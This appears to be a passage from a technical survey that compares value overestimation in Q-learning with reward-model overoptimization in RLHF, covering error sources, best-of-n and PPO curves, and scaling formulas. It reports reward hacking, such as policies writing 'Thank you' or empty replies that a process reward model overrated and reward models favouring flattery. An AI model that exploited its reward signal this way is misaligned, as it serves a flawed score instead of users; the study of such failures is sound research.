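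Overestimation did not always do harm. In *Pong*, DQN slightly overestimated its values and still played optimally.

In 2018, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained many variants of DQN on 57 games and recorded whether any value estimate went outside the possible range of −100 to 100. This happened in 61% of runs that used plain Q-learning, where the network being trained also supplies its own targets. Estimates often exceeded a million before falling back into the possible range, but none grew without limit. Selecting actions with a separate network, while still evaluating them with the network being trained, reduced the share to 33%. Taking the maximum was therefore an important cause of these extreme values, but not the only one.

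Double DQN does not eliminate overestimation either. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured overestimation on 57 games by comparing predicted values with the discounted returns that followed. Double DQN overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agents earned no reward. Double DQN's second network is an older copy of the first, so the two tend to make the same mistakes.

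Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two value functions, each using the other to evaluate its chosen actions. This lowered overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved performance in 47. Giving the two functions entirely separate networks reduced overestimation further and often made the values too low, but the overall gain over Double DQN was 23%, compared with 31% when the functions shared most of a network. On 11 of the games, also separating the functions' training data reduced overestimation again but made the agents substantially worse.

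## Where a reward model's errors come from and why they do not compound

In Q-learning, errors of at most 1 can build up to an overestimate of 81, because each estimate becomes part of the target for another. A reward model's errors don't build up this way, because developers usually freeze the model before they train the policy. If a frozen model overrates a response by half a point when policy training begins, it still overrates it by half a point when training ends.

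### What grows when the errors are fixed

The error e(x, y) is the reward-model score minus the true reward for response y to prompt x, with both on the same scale. The reward model overstates a policy's average reward by the average of e over the responses the policy produces. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, this average cannot be larger than ε, whether the developer used PPO or best-of-n and however long training ran. Improvement over the reference policy can be overstated by up to 2ε, because the scores may be too high by ε for the trained policy's responses and too low by ε for the reference policy's.

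Training changes which responses the policy produces. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it scores any response that opens with a compliment 2 points too high. If the reference policy opens 1% of its responses this way, its average score is 0.02 points too high. Once training has raised the share to 50%, the average is 1 point too high, and at 100% it reaches its maximum of 2 points too high. The average gap between score and quality has then grown a hundredfold, although the reward model's error on each response has not changed.

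The limit is reassuring only if ε is small, and a reward model will score any string of text, including strings that no labeler has seen. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for extreme scores in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Its scores for 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that the reward model rates highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for the chat model's text. These are scores, not errors, and a better search might have found higher ones. But none of the scores they found was close to the estimates in the millions that some DQN variants produced.

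### Noise, bias and labels that miss what people want

Some of a reward model's errors are **estimation noise**. They depend on which comparisons ended up in the dataset and on random choices during training, so they would differ if developers repeated the whole process. Gao and colleagues' labels had no noise, because they always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as better. Their proxy reward models still made errors, but more data reduced them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones did not.

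Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the outcome of reward-model training depends on chance. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out pairs of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models built on different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The model that picked a response as best also scored it higher than the other models did. All 25 models were trained on the same comparisons, so their disagreements show how much those comparisons left undetermined. The optimizer's curse also predicts these disagreements, since each model favoured responses it overrated.

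Other errors are **systematic bias**, which would return if developers retrained the reward model on similar data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time overall. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

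Part of the bias came from the training comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its training loss by giving such features a small bonus, even where they add nothing. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

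A preference for flattery is another persistent bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had favoured the correct answer to a question switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 12% to 87%. Policy training then makes the favoured feature more common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects evidence on such biases, reports that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the comparisons.

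The last source is **label mismatch**, in which the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The labelers judged what they could see, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded this behavior. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward models came closest to human judgement on list formatting, where they disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time. If people choose lists because lists look thorough rather than because they are more useful, the reward models are wrong even when they agree with people.

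Labels from a language model can have the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on a list of named behaviours and learns a weight for each. It learned from the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which was supposed to follow a written constitution for AI behaviour. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model learned a positive weight for it.

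Of these sources, only estimation noise fits the optimizer's curse, which assumes estimates that would be right on average if the analysts repeated their study. Suppose a flattering response has a true reward of 0, and its score combines a systematic bias of 1 with noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a simple statistical model, four times as many comparisons would halve the noise to 0.5, but the average score would stay at 1, so the reward model would overrate this response on average even without selection.

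Best-of-n still picks flattering responses too often, just as it picks long ones too often when a reward model overrates length, so in that sense selection on error covers all three sources. But estimating the noise and shrinking the scores accordingly would not correct the bias. Label mismatch is even harder to detect, because held-out labels would contain the same mistake. The experiments by Gao and colleagues could not include label mismatch, because their gold model both labeled the data and defined quality. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on overoptimization.

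### An overrated action and an overrated response

An online Q-learning agent can discover its errors by acting on them. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 1, but the agent's estimate is 5. The agent takes the action because it looks best, receives 1 and, with a step size of 0.5, lowers its estimate to 3. If the action still looks best, the next two attempts lower the estimate to 2 and then 1.5. The agent tries overrated actions most often, so it corrects their estimates the most. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

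They also found that bootstrapping can keep an agent from correcting its errors. In a task with several steps, the target for one state's value includes the estimated value of a later state. If that estimate is wrong, the agent will keep learning the wrong value for the earlier state, however often it returns there, until the estimate improves. Their example is a small tree of seven states with rewards only at the ends of its branches. Every episode starts at the root, but few reach any particular end state. The agent therefore updates the root most often, although the root's errors come from the end states. When a neural network also treats some of the states as similar, correcting one state's value can make another's less accurate.

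Kumar and colleagues proved that in some tasks of this kind, the number of training rounds needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. In a simulation, they found long periods in which errors tended to grow in the states that the policy visited most. When the agent learned from true values instead, visiting a state tended to reduce the error there. Q-learning can therefore correct its own errors, but not reliably.

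A policy trained against a frozen reward model gets no evidence that a score is wrong. If it finds a response that the reward model overrates by 4 points, that response earns the same inflated score every time, and PPO makes it more likely. Training reflects real quality only through the original comparisons, unless developers stop to collect new ones. The reward model would be easy to correct in one respect, since it learns directly from labels and not from its own estimates, but it repeats its mistakes because it receives no new labels.

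### Why offline reinforcement learning is the closer relative

An offline agent is in a similar position, because it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions for itself. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) contrasts it with an online agent, which would choose an overrated action more often, collect data on it and correct the estimate. Without that correction, overestimation can be catastrophic. Much of the danger comes from actions missing from the dataset, because a neural network still assigns them values by extrapolation, and some of those values will be too high.

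RLHF has the same structure. The comparisons are fixed, and policy training searches for high scores among responses that nobody has compared. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* formulates the task as an offline problem, in which the learner receives a fixed set of prompts, response pairs and preferences and must find a policy that scores well on the true reward behind those preferences.

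But offline Q-learning also bootstraps. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum in the target can select an action that never appears in the data for that state, and the error then spreads back to earlier states. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* also describes a feedback loop between nearby values, similar to the one Chen and colleagues proposed for DQN. A frozen reward model has neither problem. It resembles an offline learner whose tasks all end after a single decision, so no later estimate enters the target.

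This difference affects which remedies have a counterpart in RLHF. *SMAC* (2026) lists three approaches that most offline methods use: keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, keeping unseen actions out of the targets, or lowering the estimated values of unseen actions. A KL penalty resembles the first, and a pessimistic reward model resembles the third. The second has no equivalent, because training a standard reward model involves no bootstrapped targets.

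### Why only errors within a prompt matter

The Bradley-Terry model leaves more than one overall constant undetermined. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, one can add a different constant C(x) to the scores for each prompt x without changing any predicted preference:

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Labelers compare two poems, or two answers to a tax question, but never a poem with a tax answer. The reward model could therefore score all tax answers 5 points higher and fit the data equally well.

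The extra 5 points would not affect the policy either. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, so the constant leaves the ranking unchanged. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. Only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt can mislead the policy.

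In Q-learning, overestimating every action in a state by the same amount makes moves that lead to that state look too good. Single-turn RLHF has no equivalent problem, because the user supplies the prompt and the policy cannot steer towards prompts with inflated scores.

The constant also affects how to measure overstatement, because an average of raw scores over many prompts mixes the reward model's errors with arbitrary constants. Subtracting the reference policy's average score on the same prompt removes the constants. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to compare scores from different reward models, so they added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

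### What the value network in PPO does

PPO's value network V, which predicts the reward still to come, could in principle bring value overestimation into RLHF. For each token, PPO calculates an error

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where s_t is the text before token t and r_t is the reward for that token. PPO then estimates the token's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected, by adding up this error and later ones with shrinking weights:

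advantage = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the advantage depends on the network's prediction at the next token, which is bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward minus V(s_t).

When PPO uses λ = 1, the value function V serves only as a baseline that makes updates less noisy, and errors in it do not bias the updates. Raising V(s_t) by 1 lowers the advantage of every possible next token by 1, and because the tokens' probabilities must sum to 1, the effects cancel on average. At lower values of λ, errors in V can bias the updates, but PPO still never picks the highest of several value estimates, so it lacks the step that makes Q-learning favour upward errors. V can still be far too high compared with real quality, as Dai and colleagues argue, if it learns from rewards that are too high.

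In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF needs bootstrapping by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at 1, where there is no bootstrapping. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained language model, which concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. This already makes the updates fairly stable, they argue, so reducing the noise further is not worth the bias that bootstrapping adds.

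They then removed the value network. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler policy gradient method, can treat the whole response as one action. In a version called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, their advantages are 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave these advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels here too. Across their models and datasets, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

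Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a value network, such as best-of-n, so bootstrapping does not explain it. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall under best-of-n. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the curves for best-of-n and PPO looked similar, although PPO reached a higher peak.

RLOO can also fail. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used it to train language models on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In the more stable version, run without access to correct answers, the process reward rose sharply at around step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the reward model rated them highly. The training used no value network whose estimates could have been too high.

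### Where both kinds of error meet

*Stop Summation* also describes an exception to the limit of ε. If training adds up the scores of all the steps in a response, the errors add up too. Ten steps each overrated by 0.2 make the response overrated by 2, even though the reward model is frozen and nothing bootstraps. Cheng and colleagues found that adding up the scores made training collapse at about training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. In one example, the reward model scored steps that discussed the problem higher than steps that tried to solve it, and the updates favoured discussion without a solution.

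Their alternative values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If every score is off by at most ε, the minimum is off by at most ε, however many steps there are. In the example with ten overrated steps, the overstatement falls from 2 to 0.2. Training stayed stable for at least 200 training steps and reached an average accuracy of 49.3%. The change delayed the failure but did not prevent it, as the replies at training step 270 show. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3% and reduced the exploitation of the reward model.

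Some process reward models are effectively action values, because they predict whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes how to train one without bootstrapping, by having the language model finish the partial solution several times and averaging the results. With eight attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the average has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, so the optimizer's curse describes its error well if a system later picks the step with the highest score.

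*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a process reward model with bootstrapping. The target for one step includes the model's own estimate for a later step, so an error can spread backwards as it does in Q-learning. Two features limit this spread: the later step is the one that actually followed in the sampled solution, not the best of several, and every target is restricted to values between 0 and 1. The reward model improved best-of-n accuracy by up to 6.6% and tree search by up to 23.7%, so bootstrapping does not necessarily make a reward model worse.

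Another feature of Q-learning reappears in language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many turns. An agent's action affects what it sees next, so the agent can steer towards situations that look better than they are. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that sample several actions at each turn and choose among them with a critic, a network trained to estimate action values. If those values are correct, this can only improve on the original policy. The paper shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the chosen actions are on average at least as good as the original policy's typical action in the situations the improved agent reaches. This condition can fail if the critic favours overrated actions.

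There is an even closer combination in robotics. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for robot actions on bootstrapped targets, then freezes it and uses it to steer a pretrained policy towards actions with higher estimated value. The targets use the next action the policy actually took, which avoids the upward bias from taking a maximum. Other errors can still build up while the critic is being trained, and once it is frozen, poor results on the robot no longer correct them.

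## Whether true reward falls or only lags behind the score

As a policy shifts towards responses that a frozen reward model overrates, the gap between score and quality widens, but the responses can still be getting better. In the earlier best-of-n example with normally distributed errors, true value kept rising with n even as the score overstated it by more. A model of overoptimization also has to explain why true reward sometimes falls.

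### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Later work builds on a measurement by Gao and colleagues. They used the InstructGPT setting, with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy in most experiments. Their gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% for validation and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

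Gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The PPO formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

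The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

For PPO, the slope is α − β − β log d, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β·e^(α/β − 1)

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the peak's position, not its height.)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. By d = 5, the gold score is back to zero under the formula, so the selected responses are no better than the initial policy's. For PPO, the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4 give a peak gold score of 1.8 at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. The PPO score then falls more slowly, reaching zero at d = 12.2.

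In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In PPO, a single α worked for every size, so the reward models differed only in β. Larger reward models therefore did better mainly because the losses set in later. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

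### Why independent noise predicts only a lag

If errors are normal, independent of true value and equally spread, expected true value rises with the score, so the winner's expected true value cannot fall as n grows. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both had a variance of 1, the winner's true value is between 0.91 and 0.94 times d for n between 4 and 1,000, and its score is between 1.82 and 1.89 times d. The best-of-n formula therefore fits with an α of about 0.93 and a β of about zero.

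A mathematical limit explains why d is a natural scale here. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider true rewards that are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most

σ√(2K)

which is 1.41σd. To see where this comes from, suppose a policy raises the average of a normal distribution by m without changing its spread. This costs m²/(2σ²) nats, and solving for m gives the limit. Even a perfect reward model could therefore produce no more than steady growth in d.

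Gao and colleagues interpret α this way. In their experiments, the proxy scores also grew roughly in proportion to d, but at a rate higher than α. They attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart, the part of a high score that is just noise. In the example, the score grows by about 1.86 per unit of d and the true value by 0.93, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

This leaves the β term unexplained. The division between α and β is also only approximate, because a straight line predicted proxy scores poorly at higher divergences. It assumes that selection on noise affects only α, which may not hold if some responses have noisier scores than others.

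### How unequal errors can make true reward fall

Suppose that 99% of sampled responses are ordinary, and their true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are of an unusual kind that the reward model cannot judge well, and they all have a true value of −2. The reward model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for ordinary responses and 3 for unusual ones.

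Scores of ordinary responses have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so an ordinary response with score s has an expected true value of s/1.25, or 0.8s. An unusual response is worth −2 whatever its score. Let f₁ be the density of ordinary scores, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.25, and f₂ the density of unusual scores, which is normal with mean −2 and variance 9. Among responses with score s, the share of unusual ones is

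w(s) = 0.01 f₂(s) / [0.99 f₁(s) + 0.01 f₂(s)]

and the expected true value is (1 − w) · 0.8s − 2w.

| Score | Share of unusual responses | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 23% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 85% | −1.1 |

Expected true reward rises with the score up to about 3.5. Above that, a high score is increasingly likely to come from a large error on a bad response.

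To find the result of best-of-n, let f be the density of all scores and F(s) the share of responses that score below s. The winner has score s if one response scores s and the other n − 1 score lower, so its score has density n·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹·f(s). Averaging the expected true value over this density numerically gives:

| Responses sampled (n) | Average winning score | Chance that the winner is unusual | Average true value of the winner |
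|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 27% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 82% | −1.0 |

At n = 1,000, for example, 73% of winners are ordinary and have an average true value of 2.93. The other 27% have a true value of −2, so the average over all winners is 2.14 − 0.54 = 1.60. The score rises throughout, but the winner's average true value peaks at about 2.1, near n = 200. At n = 10,000 it is well below that of a randomly chosen response, which averages −0.02.

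Selection on unbiased, normally distributed errors can therefore produce the whole rise and fall. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal but their spread depends on true value, the winner's true value approaches the level with the largest spread as n grows. This happens because the log density of a high score s depends on s²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread. A difference in spread changes the log density in proportion to s², while a difference in true value changes it only in proportion to s, so the spread matters more at high enough scores.

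They also simulated best-of-n with errors of this kind. When the spread of the errors increased with true value, true value was still rising at n = 512 in all six settings. When the spread was larger for worse responses, true value clearly fell in four of the six. In one setting where it fell, the score ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time, so a standard accuracy test might have missed the problem.

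Yano and colleagues estimate where the decline begins on problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal draws is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the highest right and wrong scores equal gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

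The formula for n* applies when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. It estimates where wrong answers catch up, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks. If the means are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* is about 3,000, so small changes in the errors can move the turning point a long way.

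The optimizer's curse also covers errors of unequal size. If Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy could identify the unusual responses in the example, it would assign each a value of −2, and they would no longer be selected. But the curse does not predict which responses have large errors, so by itself it does not predict a fall in true reward.

A fall doesn't require noise either. Suppose the reward model gave every unusual response a score of exactly 4. A sample of 100 would contain at least one of them 63% of the time, and when it did, one of them would almost always get the highest score. So we can't tell from a rise and fall in gold reward whether the cause is noise or a systematic bias.

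### Why DQN's falling scores have a different cause

DQN can show a similar pattern. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, van Hasselt and colleagues saw game scores drop when value estimates began to climb far above their true level. A developer who watched only the estimates would have thought training was going well, as would one who watched only the proxy reward during reward-model overoptimization.

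In Q-learning, though, even equally spread errors can make the agent's choices worse. In the earlier example with two moves, the worse move led to a state with more actions, where the maximum had a larger upward bias. Bootstrapping passed the inflated value back to earlier states, so the agent chose the worse move. Best-of-n adds no such bias, because every response goes through the same single comparison.

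One could tell the two failures apart by scoring the same items repeatedly during training. A DQN's estimates for a fixed set of states can become less accurate as training continues, because the targets change. A frozen reward model gives a fixed set of responses the same scores throughout training. The policy gets worse because it produces responses that the reward model scores less reliably. A developer can recover the earlier quality by going back to a smaller n in best-of-n sampling or to an earlier checkpoint.

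The analogy therefore gives only limited support for predicting that true reward will fall. Q-learning and RLHF both favor options whose value is overestimated, which can lower true reward if poor options are overestimated by enough. But Q-learning can also create unequal errors by bootstrapping from biased maxima, which a standard reward model does not do.

### Best-of-n curves on newer models

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true reward can change as n grows: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They state a theorem that it can change direction at most once, for any true reward function.

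Gui and colleagues show that, as the number of sampled responses n grows, the true reward of the highest-scoring one changes direction no more often than expected quality does as the score rises, and expected quality can change direction several times. Suppose responses in the lower half of scores are worth 0.2, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles 0.7, those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles 0.2, and the rest 0.9. The highest-scoring of n responses is then worth 0.45 on average at n = 1, 0.65 at n = 10, 0.24 at n = 500 and 0.90 at n = 50,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher value, although few could afford 50,000 samples.

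Khalaf and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to Gao's. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, a larger reward model that served as the gold model. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell. In others, the proxy's scores differed so much from the gold model's that it was best not to select at all.

Gui and colleagues looked for falls in accuracy in a public collection of model answers, with 32 answers to each question. They tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as average. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy on these problems peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, it declined from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1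 points.

In a separate test, they sampled 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, MATH-500 and GSM8K. When four reward models were given the question and answer in the usual format, there was no statistically clear fall in accuracy with any of them. With one model, accuracy did clearly fall on MATH-500 when the model was given only the answers, peaking at n = 4 and dropping 6 points by n = 256. But there was no clear fall when the question was hidden and the usual chat format was kept, so the change of format may have been partly responsible.

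True reward has more chance to fall with larger samples. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and scored them with six reward models near the top of a 2025 benchmark. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, as their explanation of a fall requires. Accuracy kept rising in some settings but levelled off or fell in others.

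*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell. Gui and colleagues had found no clear fall on GSM8K, so the task alone evidently does not determine whether accuracy falls.

Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment on current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues instead modelled the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach, which grew in line with

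a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. For noiseless labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root. Under either formula, gains slow down sharply. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

This result describes the height of the peak, not the shape of the curve around it, so it is compatible with Gao's best-of-n formula but does not test it.

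### Training curves and the fitted formulas

The most detailed recent training curves come from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that state in words which of two stories is better. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, as the gold judge to label training data for proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO), which repeatedly samples two new responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

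The gold judge compared the policies in pairs, and its choices determined their Elo ratings. Some policies were still improving late in training, but others had fallen well below their peak. One policy with 4 billion parameters was trained with a proxy judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by training step 460. A policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step.

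Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained by judges that answered directly reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. These policies also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130. The gold judge also answered directly, which may have favoured proxy judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare outputs from two of the settings, policies trained by direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question.

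These runs do not test the PPO formula. They used a different training method, and the surviving records of KL divergence had been smoothed, so Raychev and colleagues declined to infer a precise relationship between divergence and quality from them.

*RePO* (2025) uses the PPO formula for a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But it replaces the gold reward with how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's output, and d with the average margin by which the policy favours preferred responses. A good fit would show that the formula can describe another curve that rises and falls, but it would not show that α and β mean the same thing there.

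The rise and fall has recurred on newer models, though not in every setting. Gao's two formulas describe one set of experiments well, but none of these studies refits them to current reward models with the original measures of reward and divergence.

Extrapolating these formulas to other reward models is risky. In the example with unusual responses, the best-of-n formula can match the true values at n = 10 and n = 100 exactly, with α ≈ 1.24 and β ≈ 0.10. It then predicts a true value of about 2.8 at n = 10,000, but the actual value is −1.0. Measurements at small n give little warning because, as Gui and colleagues show, responses in the top fraction δ of scores have little influence on the result until n approaches 1/δ. An error confined to the top 0.1% may therefore not matter until a developer samples about 1,000 responses.

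## What changes when a policy gradient replaces the argmax

The optimizer's curse concerns the option with the highest estimate. Best-of-n picks that option, and Q-learning uses its estimated value in the training target, but PPO never computes a maximum over options. One could object that the curse therefore has little to do with most RLHF.

A variation on the earlier best-of-n example answers this objection. True values and errors again each have a variance of 1, so scores have a variance of 2. The new policy multiplies the probability of each response with score s by exp(s/0.8) and rescales, instead of picking the highest-scoring response. This policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 0.8. With normal distributions, weighting by exp(ks) raises the average score by k times the variance of the scores, and the average true value by k times the covariance of true values with scores. Here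 k is 1.25, so the average score rises by 2.5 and the average true value by 1.25. Best-of-16 gave the same two figures, so half of the apparent gain is error under both methods.

Aouad and colleagues also tried this kind of exponential weighting in place of best-of-n in their experiments with trained reward models. Peak gold reward grew with the number of comparisons in nearly the same way under both methods. However, they did not train a policy, whereas PPO trains one towards high scores in many small steps.

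### Overestimation after one small step

Fujimoto and colleagues asked whether small steps cause overestimation in actor-critic methods, which train a critic to estimate action values and an actor to choose actions. They studied deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for tasks such as moving a robot's joints. Each action is a list of numbers, so the agent cannot compare all actions to find the best. Instead, the actor outputs one action for each state, and training changes the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of that action's value fastest.

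Their argument compares two updates of the same small length from the current policy. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to a policy π_approx. The other follows the gradient of the true value, which the agent doesn't know, and leads to π_true. Q̂(π) is the average value the critic assigns to a policy's actions, and Q(π) is their true average value.

1. Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q̂(π_true), because the critic's gradient is the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest.
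2. Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_approx), because the true gradient is the direction in which the true value rises fastest.
3. Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true), by assumption. On average, the critic does not underestimate the policy that the true gradient leads to.

Together these give

Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_approx)

so the critic's value for the new policy is at least as high as the true value.

This argument has the same structure as Ben-Haim's proof of the optimizer's curse, with π_true in place of the truly best option. In that proof, the best option's error averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is best. Here the third step has to be an assumption, because earlier versions of the same critic shaped the current policy, and the critic's errors near that policy may be unusual.

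The two updates must also have the same length. If they didn't, a critic whose values rise too slowly would produce a shorter step and might underestimate the value of the resulting policy. In an appendix, Fujimoto and colleagues cover updates of unequal length under the stricter assumption that the critic is right on average for policies along the first part of the path towards π_true.

One can work out the size of the effect for plain gradient ascent, where the step is proportional to the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the true value and e the gradient of the critic's error, so that the critic's gradient is g + e. A small step α(g + e) then has these effects:

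predicted gain = α|g + e|²

true gain = α(|g|² + g·e)

overstatement = α(|e|² + g·e)

The product g·e is positive when the error slopes the same way as the true value and negative when it slopes the opposite way. If g·e averages zero, the average overstatement is α|e|², which cannot be negative. The fraction of the average predicted gain that is real is then |g|² / (|g|² + |e|²), which has the same form as the fraction b for best-of-n. With g = (1, 0), e = (0, 1) and α = 0.1, the critic predicts a gain of 0.2 and the true gain is 0.1.

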